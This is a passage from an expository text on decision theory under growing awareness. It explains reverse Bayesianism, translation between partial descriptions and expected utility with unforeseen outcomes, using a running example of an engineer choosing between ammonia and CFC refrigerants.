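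The axioms require the agent to maximise expected utility for each fixed list and to obey the sure-thing principle across lists. The odds of flood against earthquake therefore cannot depend on how finely the list divides the remaining possibilities. These axioms are sufficient if each new list is finer than the last, as when someone keeps reading and doesn't forget what she has read.

If every list is available, the odds she gives between two events must also be the same whether she compares them directly or through a chain of other events. Suppose there are four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. On one list she judges "$a$ or $b$" twice as likely as "$c$ or $d$". On other lists she judges "$a$ or $b$" as likely as $c$, $c$ as likely as $b$, and $b$ as likely as "$c$ or $d$". No single set of weights fits these judgments, because the direct comparison gives odds of 2 to 1 and the chain gives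 odds of 1 to 1. Ahn and Ergin's additional axiom excludes such cases by forbidding certain cycles of bets on events that don't overlap. Forbidding all cycles would be too strong, because it would make the weights additive and remove the effect of wording.

Ahn and Ergin suggest that sensitivity to wording may reveal which contingencies an agent had failed to foresee. An experiment they cite provides some evidence for this. Business students at Duke University estimated the salaries of recent graduates, and dividing the salary ranges more finely changed their answers a lot for Harvard's law graduates but much less for graduates of their own programme. But wording also matters when people are aware of every possibility. People's estimates of how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the week depended on whether the question prompted them to think of the other six days separately or as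 one group. So if someone's judgment changes when a list becomes more detailed, that is only weak evidence of unawareness unless something else rules out differences in salience.

In this theory every list covers all the states, so a possibility that a list does not name is still included in a broader entry. Ozone loss, for example, would fall under an entry such as "no accident with the refrigerant" until a list named it separately. The theory predicts how the engineer would respond to the longer list but does not supply that list.

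The formula also gives no reason to trust either of the householder's probabilities. A more detailed list may remind her of things she might overlook, but it can also raise her probability of disaster without any new evidence. If a list divides flood into ten kinds and she gives each a weight of 1, that probability rises to 12/19, or about 63%. Ahn and Ergin quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who called indifference to wording "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable", and by that standard the theorem accurately describes a mistake in reasoning.

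### Translating between partial descriptions

A person in 1974 who tried to warn the engineer of 1930 would have to use the engineer's vocabulary. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, study this problem for any two people with different languages. In their example, one trader describes the price of oil in steps of \$10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth \$15. The second trader's statement "between 500 and 700 yuan" means between \$75 and \$105, which the first trader cannot express. The broadest statement he can make that implies it is "between \$80 and \$100", its *inner translation*. The narrowest that follows from it is "between \$70 and \$110", its *outer translation*.

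Guerdjikova and colleagues impose three conditions on translation. First, inner and outer translations in opposite directions must fit together so that neither is looser than necessary. Second, the inner translation of a statement must imply the outer one. Third, translation must preserve negation as far as the two people's awareness overlaps. A language is complete if any set of its statements has a most specific generalisation and a most general specialisation. For complete languages, they prove that a translation meets the three conditions if and only if there is a *joint state space*, a single set of states that each language describes in part.

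This theorem covers both readings of the engineer's list. If her two states implicitly include ozone loss, the outer translation of "CFCs destroy ozone" is her tautology, "ammonia would leak or it would not", and the inner translation is a contradiction. She can then infer only that the statement's probability is between 0 and 1. If she assumes in both states that CFC is harmless, none of her statements is general enough to include ozone loss, so the outer translation is undefined. The first trader is in the same position if he takes negative oil prices to be impossible and the second does not.

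The theorem concerns meaning rather than preference, so it does not provide utilities or recommend choices. An observer can use it to tell when two people's partial descriptions belong to one larger problem, whereas Schipper's lattice is built on the assumption that they do. But the joint state space may be one that neither person can understand. A translation that allows any probability for ozone loss is correct, but it does not help the engineer choose a refrigerant.

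### Betting on something new

An agent who cannot name a new possibility may still be able to judge how likely she is to meet one. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an agent who observes one object in each period and knows none of them in advance. Although she can't bet on an object she has never heard of, she can bet on patterns, such as "the second object will be the same as the first" or "the third will be new". She can describe these patterns by referring only to the times at which objects appear.

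Schipper assumes that she maximises expected utility over such bets and adds four conditions:

- She is indifferent between bets on patterns with the same numbers of repetitions. After three observations, "the first two match and the third is different" is as good a bet as "the first is different and the last two match".
- She does not treat any pattern as null.
- Her valuation of a bet that a known object will recur depends only on how often it has appeared and on the number of observations.
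- Her valuation of a bet on a new object depends only on how many different objects she has seen and on the number of observations.

These conditions hold exactly when, after $T$ observations of $k$ different objects,

$$P(\text{the next object is new}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}, \qquad P(\text{the next is object } j) = \frac{n_j - \alpha}{T + \theta},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times object $j$ has appeared, $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\theta$ is greater than $-\alpha$. A higher $\theta$ means that she expected more novelty at the outset, and a higher $\alpha$ means that past novelty leads her to expect more of it. Her choices reveal both numbers.

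Suppose the engineer has records of 100 earlier chemicals, sorted by worst effect into ten kinds. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 and $\theta$ to 1 gives a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Under this rule, the probability that CFC's worst effect is of a new kind is 1/101, or about 1%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\theta$ is still 1, the probability is 6/101, or about 5.9%.

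Unlike the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem, this gives a definite probability for an effect the engineer can't describe. It doesn't give a utility for that effect, because Schipper's bets pay a fixed sum whatever the new object turns out to be. Suppose she assumes that a new kind of effect would be as bad as an injury, at −100, and that ammonia, which has long been in use, has no unknown effects. CFC's expected utility is then about −5.9 under De Morgan's rule, which is better than ammonia's −10, but about −10.6 under the other rule. If she assumes −1000 instead, ammonia is better under both rules.

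Of the theorems in this group, this one comes closest to improving her decision, because using it requires her to put a number on what she may have missed. Schipper suggests that such rules could help with judgments about existential risk, where the historical record is short. But the theorem does not determine which $\alpha$ and $\theta$ she should have, and its symmetry condition is reasonable only if each new case comes from the same kind of process as the earlier ones. That is doubtful here, because CFCs were unusually stable compared with earlier refrigerants, and this stability caused the ozone problem.

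## Reverse Bayesianism: beliefs after a new possibility is discovered

Schipper's formula gives an agent's probability of encountering something new. Once she has encountered it and can name it, she has to revise her beliefs to include it, and the standard Bayesian rule for learning cannot do this. Some economists and philosophers instead use *reverse Bayesianism*, the rule that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. The rule follows from plausible axioms in a restricted model, but it fails as a general requirement of rationality. Even where it holds, it does not determine the probability of ozone loss, which matters most to the engineer.

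### Why conditioning cannot add a possibility

A Bayesian who learns that $A$ is true replaces her probability for each proposition $B$ with her old probability for $B$ given $A$:

$$P_A(B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)}.$$

This assigns probability zero to everything incompatible with $A$ and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion. If the engineer learns that ammonia would not leak, her probability of a leak falls from 0.1 to 0 and her probability of no leak rises from 0.9 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split the rule into two parts: the agent becomes certain of $A$, and her probabilities conditional on $A$ stay the same.

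Both parts assume that $P$ already covers every proposition involved. A proposition with probability zero stays at zero, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. A proposition missing from the algebra has no probability to rescale. Evidence can therefore shift probability among the items on the engineer's list or rule some out, but it can't add new ones. If the list includes de Canson's catch-all, "CFC has some effect I have not listed", conditioning could make the catch-all more probable, but it would not determine how much of that probability belongs to ozone loss once the engineer can tell ozone loss apart from other effects.

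### Building states from acts and outcomes

Karni and Vierø (2010) named the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013. Their model starts with the acts the agent thinks she could perform and the outcomes she thinks she could get, rather than with a list of states. A *conceivable state* is any assignment of one outcome to each act, so two acts and two outcomes give four states.

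If we ignore the extra price of CFC for now, and the engineer thinks of only two outcomes, "nobody is hurt" and "somebody is hurt", then she has four conceivable states, one for each way of assigning these outcomes to ammonia and CFC. She believes that CFC cannot hurt anybody, so the two states in which it does are null. The other two, which Karni and Vierø call *feasible*, are her familiar "no leak" and "leak".

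When she discovers a third outcome, ozone loss, the number of conceivable states rises to nine. The table shows her probabilities if she assigns ozone loss a total probability of 0.01 and is sure that ammonia cannot cause it.

| | CFC: nobody hurt | CFC: somebody hurt | CFC: ozone loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ammonia: nobody hurt** | 0.9 becomes 0.891 | 0 | new; these two |
| **Ammonia: somebody hurt** | 0.1 becomes 0.099 | 0 | share 0.01 |
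| **Ammonia: ozone loss** | new, 0 | new, 0 | new, 0 |

Discovering a new outcome always expands the state space in this model, because every old state already specifies some other outcome for each act. Discovering a new act refines the state space. With two outcomes, adding a third refrigerant splits each of the four old states in two, according to what the new refrigerant would do, which makes eight states. Karni and Vierø's historical examples are syphilis, a new outcome of a familiar act, and the nuclear chain reaction, a new way of getting familiar outcomes such as electricity and explosions.

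An agent can also discover a *link* between an act and an outcome she already knew. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that the mosquitoes carrying it bred in the bowls. Discovering a link makes feasible a null state that was already conceivable, which conditioning cannot do either.

### The axioms that connect before and after

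Karni and Vierø's agent, like Schipper's, obeys Anscombe and Aumann's axioms at each level of awareness. Further axioms connect her beliefs before and after a discovery.

*Invariant risk preferences* makes an axiom of Schipper's condition for stable utilities: she ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before. (According to Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed that this axiom follows from the others.)

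*Awareness consistency* does most of the work when the discovery is a new outcome. Let $S$ be the set of old feasible states. Suppose $f'$ and $g'$ are acts in the larger model that match the old acts $f$ and $g$ on $S$ and have the same outcomes as each other in every new feasible state. Then

$$f \succeq g \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f' \succeq^+ g',$$

where $\succeq^+$ is her ranking after the discovery. This extends the sure-thing principle to states that the agent has only just thought of.

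Two bets show why the axiom preserves the old odds. One is worth 9 units of utility if ammonia would leak, the other is worth 1 unit if it would not, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The engineer is indifferent between them, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. She then learns about ozone loss, and both bets are worth nothing in the new states. Awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent, so "no leak" must still be nine times as probable as "leak" among the states without ozone loss.

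In general, if $P^+$ is her new probability function, then for every old feasible state $s$

$$\frac{P^+(s)}{P^+(S)} = P(s).$$

Conditioning the new probabilities on the old states gives back the old probabilities, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism. For the leak, dividing its new probability, 0.099, by the new total probability of the old states, 0.99, gives its old probability, 0.1.

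A similar axiom, *projection consistency*, applies when a new act is discovered. It preserves the odds between the old states, each of which is now a set of finer states. Because these sets still include every possibility, their probabilities do not change. If the engineer hears of a third refrigerant, an ammonia leak keeps its probability of 0.1. That probability is divided somehow between the cases in which the new refrigerant would hurt somebody and those in which it would not.

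### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem fixes the ratio of 1 to 9 but not the 0.01. All three rows below satisfy every axiom. The expected utility of CFC is calculated from the earlier refrigerant numbers, where ammonia has a utility of −10.

| Probability of ozone loss | Leak, no ozone loss | No leak, no ozone loss | Expected utility of CFC | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0999 | 0.8991 | about −6 | CFC |
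| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.891 | −14.95 | Ammonia |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.63 | −303.5 | Ammonia |

Nor does the theorem fix the utility of ozone loss, since invariant risk preferences applies only to outcomes the engineer already knew.

Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious limitation. Savage's theorem doesn't specify a particular prior either. A theorist uses it to derive the prior from the agent's preferences, and can derive the 0.01 in the same way from the engineer's preferences after she has learned about ozone. The comparison is fair when the aim is to measure beliefs. But a Bayesian's prior already determines how she should respond to any evidence she can describe, whereas a reverse Bayesian needs a new probability after every discovery.

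Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in their comment *Reverse Bayesianism*, show that the theory implies little about choices among acts the agent could really perform. When she discovers a new outcome, her preferences among these acts may reverse in any way, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the outcomes. This is because awareness consistency compares only acts that agree in the new states. Ammonia and CFC do not agree there, so the axiom constrains the engineer's preferences between hypothetical bets on leaks but not her choice of refrigerant.

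The old odds do not even determine the overall probability of a leak, because they apply only to states without ozone loss. The 0.01 probability of ozone loss may lie entirely in states where ammonia would leak, entirely in states where it would not, or partly in each. The overall probability of a leak could therefore be anything from 0.099 to 0.109.

Chakravarty and colleagues close this gap with a condition they call *act independence*, under which the outcome one act would have is probabilistically independent of the outcome any other act would have. If CFC has a 1% chance of causing ozone loss and ammonia a 10% chance of leaking, the state with both has probability 0.001, the state with only ozone loss has 0.009, and the state with only a leak has 0.099. The overall probability of a leak is then 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.1, as before.

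Act independence suits acts that resemble separate slot machines. In one of Chakravarty and colleagues' examples, it fails for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both risks depend on how common the virus is. It might also fail for refrigerants if the faulty seals that let ammonia into a kitchen would also let CFC into the air. Without independence, the engineer can still work out the remaining probabilities if she knows how strongly the two events are correlated. Either way, Chakravarty and colleagues assume that she learns the 1% as part of the discovery, and their condition determines only how she should distribute it.

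The original theorem also assumes that every state the agent considered possible before a discovery remains possible afterwards. A sequel by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Viero, whose main title is also *Reverse Bayesianism*, drops this assumption, so discovering a new outcome can rule out old states as well as add new ones. Someone who becomes certain that CFCs destroy ozone no longer considers either of the engineer's two original states possible, so there are no old odds between them to preserve.

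### Savage's theorem with changing awareness

Karni and Vierø's agent can add outcomes but never split them, and their axioms rely on lotteries with known chances. Dietrich removes both restrictions. In his model, the agent moves between *contexts*. Each context has its own states and outcomes, and a ranking of all the functions from states to outcomes. The agent's lists of states and outcomes may be too coarse or incomplete compared with the theorist's more detailed description of the world.

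Dietrich uses six axioms. Three are Savage's postulates P1, P3 and P5, applied within each context. The other three adapt P2, P4 and P6 so that they also connect contexts. For instance, the adapted P2, the sure-thing principle, makes a preference between two acts independent of how the agent divides up the states in which they agree. If two acts differ only when it rains, her preference between them does not depend on how many kinds of dry weather she distinguishes.

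The agent satisfies the six axioms exactly when she maximises expected utility in every context and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules:

1. The utilities of outcomes that appear in both contexts change by at most a positive linear transformation.
2. The probabilities of events made up of states that appear in both contexts stay in proportion.
3. Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context where she can describe them. "Enough" means that they can divide the world into parts as improbable as one likes.

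Her probabilities in each context are unique, and her utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation.

Savage's theorem is the special case of Dietrich's in which awareness never changes, so there is only one context. The axioms then reduce to Savage's P1 to P6. P7 is unnecessary because Dietrich assumes finitely many outcomes. The rules about utilities and proportions hold trivially, and the rule about coin tosses becomes Savage's requirement that every event of positive probability can be divided into less probable ones.

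The engineer no longer needs her endless series of coin tosses, because Dietrich's version of P6 requires only that she be able to move to a context with finer states. She can work with "leak" and "no leak" and think about five tosses only when she needs them to compare two acts.

An agent may need to revise her utilities, which does not happen in Karni and Vierø's model. Suppose she passes through three contexts and thinks of only four of the outcomes $a$ to $f$ in each.

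| Context | Outcomes | Her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a, b, c, d$ | $b$ is as far above $a$ as $d$ is above $c$ |
| 2 | $c, d, e, f$ | $d$ is as far above $c$ as $f$ is above $e$ |
| 3 | $e, f, a, b$ | $f$ is twice as far above $e$ as $b$ is above $a$ |

Any two contexts share only one pair of outcomes, so rescaling can make their utilities match. But no single scale works for all three, because the first two rows imply that $f$ is exactly as far above $e$ as $b$ is above $a$. The problem arises because $a$ and $b$ drop out of her thinking and then return. An agent whose awareness only grows can keep one scale throughout.

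Dietrich's rule about proportions resembles reverse Bayesianism, but it is weaker when states split. If the engineer's original states both assumed that CFC was harmless, they survive the discovery of ozone loss and must keep their odds of 1 to 9. If each state instead covered both ozone loss and its absence, the discovery replaces them with four finer states. None of her old states survives, so the rule does not constrain the probability of a leak.

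Dietrich deliberately allows for this. In his example, an agent thinks war between two countries is likely when he treats "war" as a single possibility. When he distinguishes an attack by the first country from an attack by the second, he finds each implausible and so thinks war unlikely. Dietrich's axioms do not require an event to have the same probability however the agent describes it, so they allow descriptions to sway an agent, as they did Ahn and Ergin's householder.

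### When a new possibility is evidence

Bradley applies reverse Bayesianism to propositions in general, not only to the states of a particular model. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is too general, because a newly discovered possibility may favour one old possibility over another.

One of their examples is a refinement. You are wondering whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the language may be easy or hard to follow. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. To put invented numbers on this, suppose you first gave each genre a probability of 0.5. You now think there is an 80% chance that the language is easy, and that the film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if it is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller should then be

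$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62.$$

Reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 0.5, although you don't seem to have done anything irrational by changing your mind.

Among other replies, defenders of the rule can say that you already knew about the owner and should have favoured thrillers from the start, so you are only correcting a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of what you needed for this inference but lacked a necessary idea, that a film's language can be more or less difficult.

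Another reply is that the change happens in two steps. You first become aware of language difficulty and keep the probability of each genre at 0.5, then revise these probabilities in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, since you have received no new evidence. The reply also removes most of the rule's content, because if any revision may follow a moment later, the rule no longer constrains the beliefs you end up with.

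The rule never applies if every discovery replaces all the old propositions. This counts against another possible defense, which is to claim that "the film is a thriller" expresses a different proposition once you know about language levels.

Expansions can also change the odds. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, your partner is supposed to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning your surprise party. Suppose you had thought an affair 80% likely and a friendly visit 20% likely, and you now give the party a probability of 50% and keep the old odds between the other two explanations. The table uses these invented numbers.

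| Reason for the visit | What it implies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovers' meeting | Affair | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Friendly visit | Friendship | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Planning a party | Friendship | not considered | 0.5 |

The odds of an affair against friendship fall from 4:1 to 2:3, which violates reverse Bayesianism if the rule applies to all propositions. But the odds between the two old reasons are still 4:1. Karni and Vierø's theorem concerns old states, which are like the reasons in this table, so the example doesn't refute it. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is arguably sound within models of that kind.

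The example suggests a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call *Awareness Rigidity*. Under this rule, the agent's new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is true, should equal her old probabilities. The suspicious partner satisfies the rule. The filmgoer doesn't, because every possibility she now considers is a more specific version of one she had already considered, so the rule would again keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity as a general requirement, but leave open whether a rational agent could also violate it in an expansion.

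### Restricting the rule

Steele and Stefánsson also suggest keeping reverse Bayesianism for discoveries that are evidentially irrelevant to the two propositions being compared, $A$ and $B$. A discovery is irrelevant if $A$ and $B$ are both incompatible with the new possibilities, or if the odds between them, given the new possibilities, equal the old odds. The engineer's discovery meets this condition if ozone loss is independent of ammonia leaks, because the odds of a leak are then 1 to 9 whether or not CFCs destroy ozone.

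Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that neither this restriction nor any other formal one will work. Mahtani uses two cases with the same structure. In one, you are staying at Bob's flat, which he shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, you are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion. Then you learn that some show Stonehenge instead.

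The unrestricted rule gives the new possibility zero probability in both cases. "The landlord" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so each stays at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" must also remain equally likely, so "Bob" stays at 0.5 too, which leaves zero probability for another tenant. By the same argument, Stonehenge gets zero probability.

The restricted rule drops the comparison between the landlord and "a tenant", because the new possibility supports one and excludes the other. It keeps the equal odds between the landlord and Bob, since another tenant's singing would exclude both. If the other tenant receives 0.2, the landlord and Bob receive 0.4 each, which is reasonable. But for the coin, the same rule gives heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, so tails has a probability of 0.6 even though the coin is fair.

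| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Reasonable belief about the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reasonable belief about the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The old probabilities and logical relations are the same in both cases, but the reasonable revisions differ. A rule that uses only those probabilities and relations must therefore give an unreasonable revision in at least one case.

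Steele and Stefánsson's account treats each discovery as an expansion, a refinement or a sequence of the two. Discovering another tenant is an expansion relative to "Bob" but a refinement relative to "a tenant", and the two changes cannot be separated. Mahtani grants that Steele and Stefánsson did not design their account for such cases. But these cases are common, because people often know only one way something could happen and then discover others.

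In a variation on the refrigerant example, suppose the engineer had given a 2% probability to CFC being harmful, and poisoning was the only kind of harm she could think of. When she learns about ozone loss, she could divide the 2% between poisoning and ozone loss, as with the coin, or add to it, as with the tenant. The right answer depends on where the 2% came from, which her probabilities alone don't show. If it was the share of new chemicals that had turned out to be harmful in any way, she has a reason to divide it. If it came from tests on mice and birds, which could reveal only poisoning, she should add to it.

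Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in attitudes the agent already had but wasn't conscious of. If you had known Bob's cosy flat for years, you would be astonished to find another tenant there, but if you were visiting for the first time and it looked like communal accommodation, you would be only mildly surprised. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so something else in your mind must explain the difference. If you already had an unconscious probability for another tenant, and new evidence made you think of that possibility, ordinary conditioning could account for the change in your beliefs.

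This is plausible for a visitor who understands what another tenant would be, but much less plausible for the engineer in 1930, who had never connected refrigerants with the ozone layer. Mahtani does not try to explain cases that may involve radically new concepts, so the proposal helps least with the discoveries that are hardest to foresee.

### Experiments on unforeseen events

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ran two experiments to test whether participants kept the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities the same after encountering unforeseen events. They found no systematic deviation from this rule. The experiments were pre-registered, according to another version of *Reverse Bayesianism*, and participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable.

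Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues' published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that participants followed the rule when the changed situation still contained elements of the old one, but eventually abandoned their old model for a quite different one when a complete change of regime was possible.

A lack of systematic deviation does not show that each person kept the old odds exactly, since individual errors could cancel out. An experiment also cannot establish that people ought to follow the rule. But the exception resembles an example that Steele and Stefánsson take from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, physicists added it to their list of theories and also changed how likely they thought it was that the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, so they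 did not keep their old odds on everything else.

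## Karni and Vierø: keeping expected utility when surprises are expected

The agent in Karni and Vierø's first theorem can repeatedly discover new outcomes, but each time she treats her updated list as complete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014; final version 2017) extends the theory to an agent who suspects that her acts may have outcomes she cannot describe. This agent still maximises expected utility. Her choices reveal how probable she thinks a discovery is and how good or bad she expects it to be, but some of those choices involve bets that may be impossible to pay out.

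### An outcome called "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø again build each state by assigning an outcome to every act, but they add an outcome $x$, meaning "none of the listed outcomes". It may stand for one unlisted outcome, many, or none.

The engineer has listed three outcomes: an injury (−100), the extra price of CFC (−5) and neither (0). Adding the unlisted outcome $x$ gives each refrigerant four possible outcomes, which makes 16 states. Nine of these are *fully describable*, because they mention only listed outcomes, and the other seven include $x$. Most of the 16 are null for her, because she is sure that ammonia leads either to an injury or to no harm, and that CFC leads either to the extra price or to $x$. Suppose she thinks CFC has a 1% chance of leading to $x$, whether or not ammonia would leak.

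| | CFC: extra price | CFC: something unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Ammonia: injury** | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| **Ammonia: no harm** | 0.891 | 0.009 |

### What she must be able to rank

Savage's agent would measure the value of $x$ with a constant act that yields $x$ in every state. Karni and Vierø exclude this act because they require that every bet can be settled once the uncertainty is over. A promise to deliver "something not on the list" has a definite meaning only if something new has turned up. An act may therefore yield $x$ only in states that already include $x$, though it may yield any listed outcome in any state. The agent ranks all such acts and lotteries over them.

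Her ranking must satisfy the following axioms:

- She obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries over acts.
- She is indifferent between two lotteries over acts if they give every outcome the same chance in every state.
- *Monotonicity*: she ranks lotteries over listed outcomes the same way in every state that is not null. If the lotteries may also yield $x$, she ranks them the same way in every non-null state that includes $x$.
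- She is not indifferent between everything.
- *Separability*: how she ranks $x$ against listed outcomes, in the states that include $x$, does not depend on what she would get in the fully describable states.

In most theories, separability follows from the independence axiom, but here it doesn't, because no act yields $x$ in a fully describable state. Without separability, the utility of $x$ could vary with the rest of the act.

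Let $D$ be the set of fully describable states and $N$ the set of the others. If the axioms hold, the agent ranks acts by

$$EU(f) = \sum_{s \in D} \pi(s)\,U(f(s)) + \sum_{s \in N} \pi(s)\,U^*(f(s)),$$

where the probability function $\pi$ is unique and $U^*$ agrees with $U$ on every listed outcome but also gives a utility to $x$. The formula has two elements that ordinary expected utility lacks: $\pi(N)$, which is the probability of a discovery, and $U^*(x)$, the utility of the unknown. If every state in $N$ is null, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

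### How much is the unknown worth?

Ammonia is worth −10 to the engineer whether or not CFC has an unlisted effect. If she is indifferent between the two refrigerants, then

$$0.99 \times (-5) + 0.01 \times U^*(x) = -10,$$

so the unknown must be worth −505.

Karni and Vierø measure this utility in their proof without using the 1%. The engineer supposes that an unlisted outcome has turned up, and compares an injury with a gamble that yields the unlisted outcome with some probability and no harm otherwise. If the unlisted outcome has a utility of −505, she is indifferent when the probability is about 19.8%, because 0.198 × (−505) is about −100, the utility of an injury. If she thought the unlisted outcome was better than an injury but worse than no harm, she would compare it with a gamble between an injury and no harm.

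The engineer's choice of refrigerant alone could not have revealed that her utility for the unlisted outcome was −505, because different combinations of probability and utility can produce the same choice. An engineer who gives the unlisted outcome probability $p$ is indifferent between the refrigerants if her utility for that outcome is $-5 - 5/p$.

| Probability of an unlisted outcome under CFC | Utility that makes her indifferent |
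|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5005 |
| 1% | −505 |
| 10% | −55 |

A bet on discovery distinguishes between these three engineers. Suppose each can choose between a prize if CFC would have an unlisted effect and the same prize with a known chance. An engineer who is indifferent when the known chance is 1% gives the unlisted effect a probability of 1%. The prize is a listed outcome, so how good or bad she thinks an unlisted effect would be doesn't change the chance at which she is indifferent.

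Karni and Vierø avoid the non-unique probabilities of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory by assuming monotonicity, which means that a bet's prize is worth the same whether or not something new turns up. Suppose the prize would be worth half as much after an unlisted effect. An engineer who thinks such an effect has a 1% chance will then bet as if the chance were about 0.5%. An observer who combined this figure with her indifference between the refrigerants would conclude that she values an unlisted effect at about −1005 instead of −505.

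The method also needs some states in which nothing is hidden, to serve as a benchmark. Steele and Stefánsson point out that it fails if the agent suspects an unknown factor behind every possibility on her list. If the engineer thought that even "pay the extra price" might hide something that matters to her, she would have no fully specified outcome to compare the unknown with.

### When the outcome would prevent payment

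The states in this theory describe what each act would lead to. A bet on discovery is therefore a bet on what CFC *would* do, and taking the bet is an alternative to using CFC. Suppose the unlisted effect would kill everybody. If people use CFC, nobody will be left to pay the bet. If they don't, the effect may never be discovered, so nobody will know the engineer has won. The bet makes sense only if scientists could discover the danger without first suffering it. Ozone loss was such a danger, although a bet made in 1930 would have taken more than four decades to settle.

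Gambles that deliver the unknown outcome itself are more doubtful. To settle the 19.8% gamble, somebody would have to cause or prevent ozone loss depending on the result of a lottery. Karni and Vierø could reply that after the discovery everybody at least understands what this would mean. That makes the comparison meaningful, but their own requirement was that somebody could settle the bet.

Paying the prize in advance would avoid part of the problem. The engineer could accept \$100 now and agree to repay a larger sum if nothing new has turned up by a fixed date. She would have enjoyed the money even if a catastrophe followed, and the largest repayment she would agree to indicates how probable she thinks the catastrophe is. But the acts in the theorem yield their outcomes after the uncertainty is over, so an observer who used this method would need a further assumption about how she values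 money at different times.

### One number for very different unknowns

The engineer may value the unlisted effect at −505 because she expects something moderately terrible, or because she thinks it equally likely to be trivial (−10) or as bad as ozone loss (−1000), which average to −505. Only the average matters for her choice between ammonia and CFC.

The spread matters if she can investigate first. Suppose a laboratory could tell her whether the unlisted effect, if there is one, would be trivial or terrible. If it would be trivial, CFC is worth −5.05 and she should choose it. If it would be terrible, CFC is worth −14.95 and she should choose ammonia, at −10. Before she hears the answer, her prospects are worth the average of −5.05 and −10, or about −7.5, which is 2.5 better than choosing without the laboratory's help. The same investigation is worthless to an engineer who is certain that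 the effect would be worth −505. The single number is enough to represent either engineer's choice of refrigerant, but we can't use it to work out which of them should pay for research.

The theory also gives the unknown the same utility whichever act leads to it. People had used ammonia for decades, so the engineer might reasonably think that any unlisted effect of ammonia would be minor, with a utility of −20, while an unlisted effect of CFC would have a utility of −505. She would then prefer the unknown to an injury in a state where ammonia leads to the unknown, but prefer the injury in a state where CFC does. This violates monotonicity, so Karni and Vierø's theorem does not apply to her, even though her attitude is sensible.

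### Evidence that an agent expects surprises

An agent's choices can be evidence that she suspects her list is incomplete. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between an established drug and a new one that did better in trials. If asked to bet, the patient bets that the new drug is more likely to work, but she takes the old one. If success and failure were the only outcomes she considered, each bet would replicate taking the corresponding drug, and her choices would be inconsistent. They are consistent if she fears side effects that nobody has identified. But a side effect that she knew about and the observer had overlooked would produce the same pattern, so the inference depends on how well the observer knows her list.

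The economist Evan Piermont starts from preferences that hold on the condition that some listed event occurs, which he calls contingency plans. Steele and Stefánsson report that he uses them to characterise formally an agent who anticipates becoming aware of more. Suppose the engineer would prefer CFC on the condition that it had only listed effects, yet she chooses ammonia. An observer can infer that she expects CFC's unlisted effects to be bad enough and probable enough to reverse her preference.

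### After a discovery

When the engineer learns about ozone loss, each state that included $x$ splits, as de Canson's catch-all does. Karni and Vierø keep the reverse Bayesian rule but apply it separately to two groups of states. The odds among the old fully describable states stay the same, and so do the odds among the old states that included $x$, each of which is now a set of finer states. Probability can move between the two groups.

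The rule therefore allows her to become either more or less confident in her list. All the rows below are consistent with it.

| | Listed effects only | Ozone loss | Something still unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 99% | not considered | 1% |
| After: fewer surprises left | 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| After: as many as before | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| After: more than she thought | 96% | 1% | 3% |

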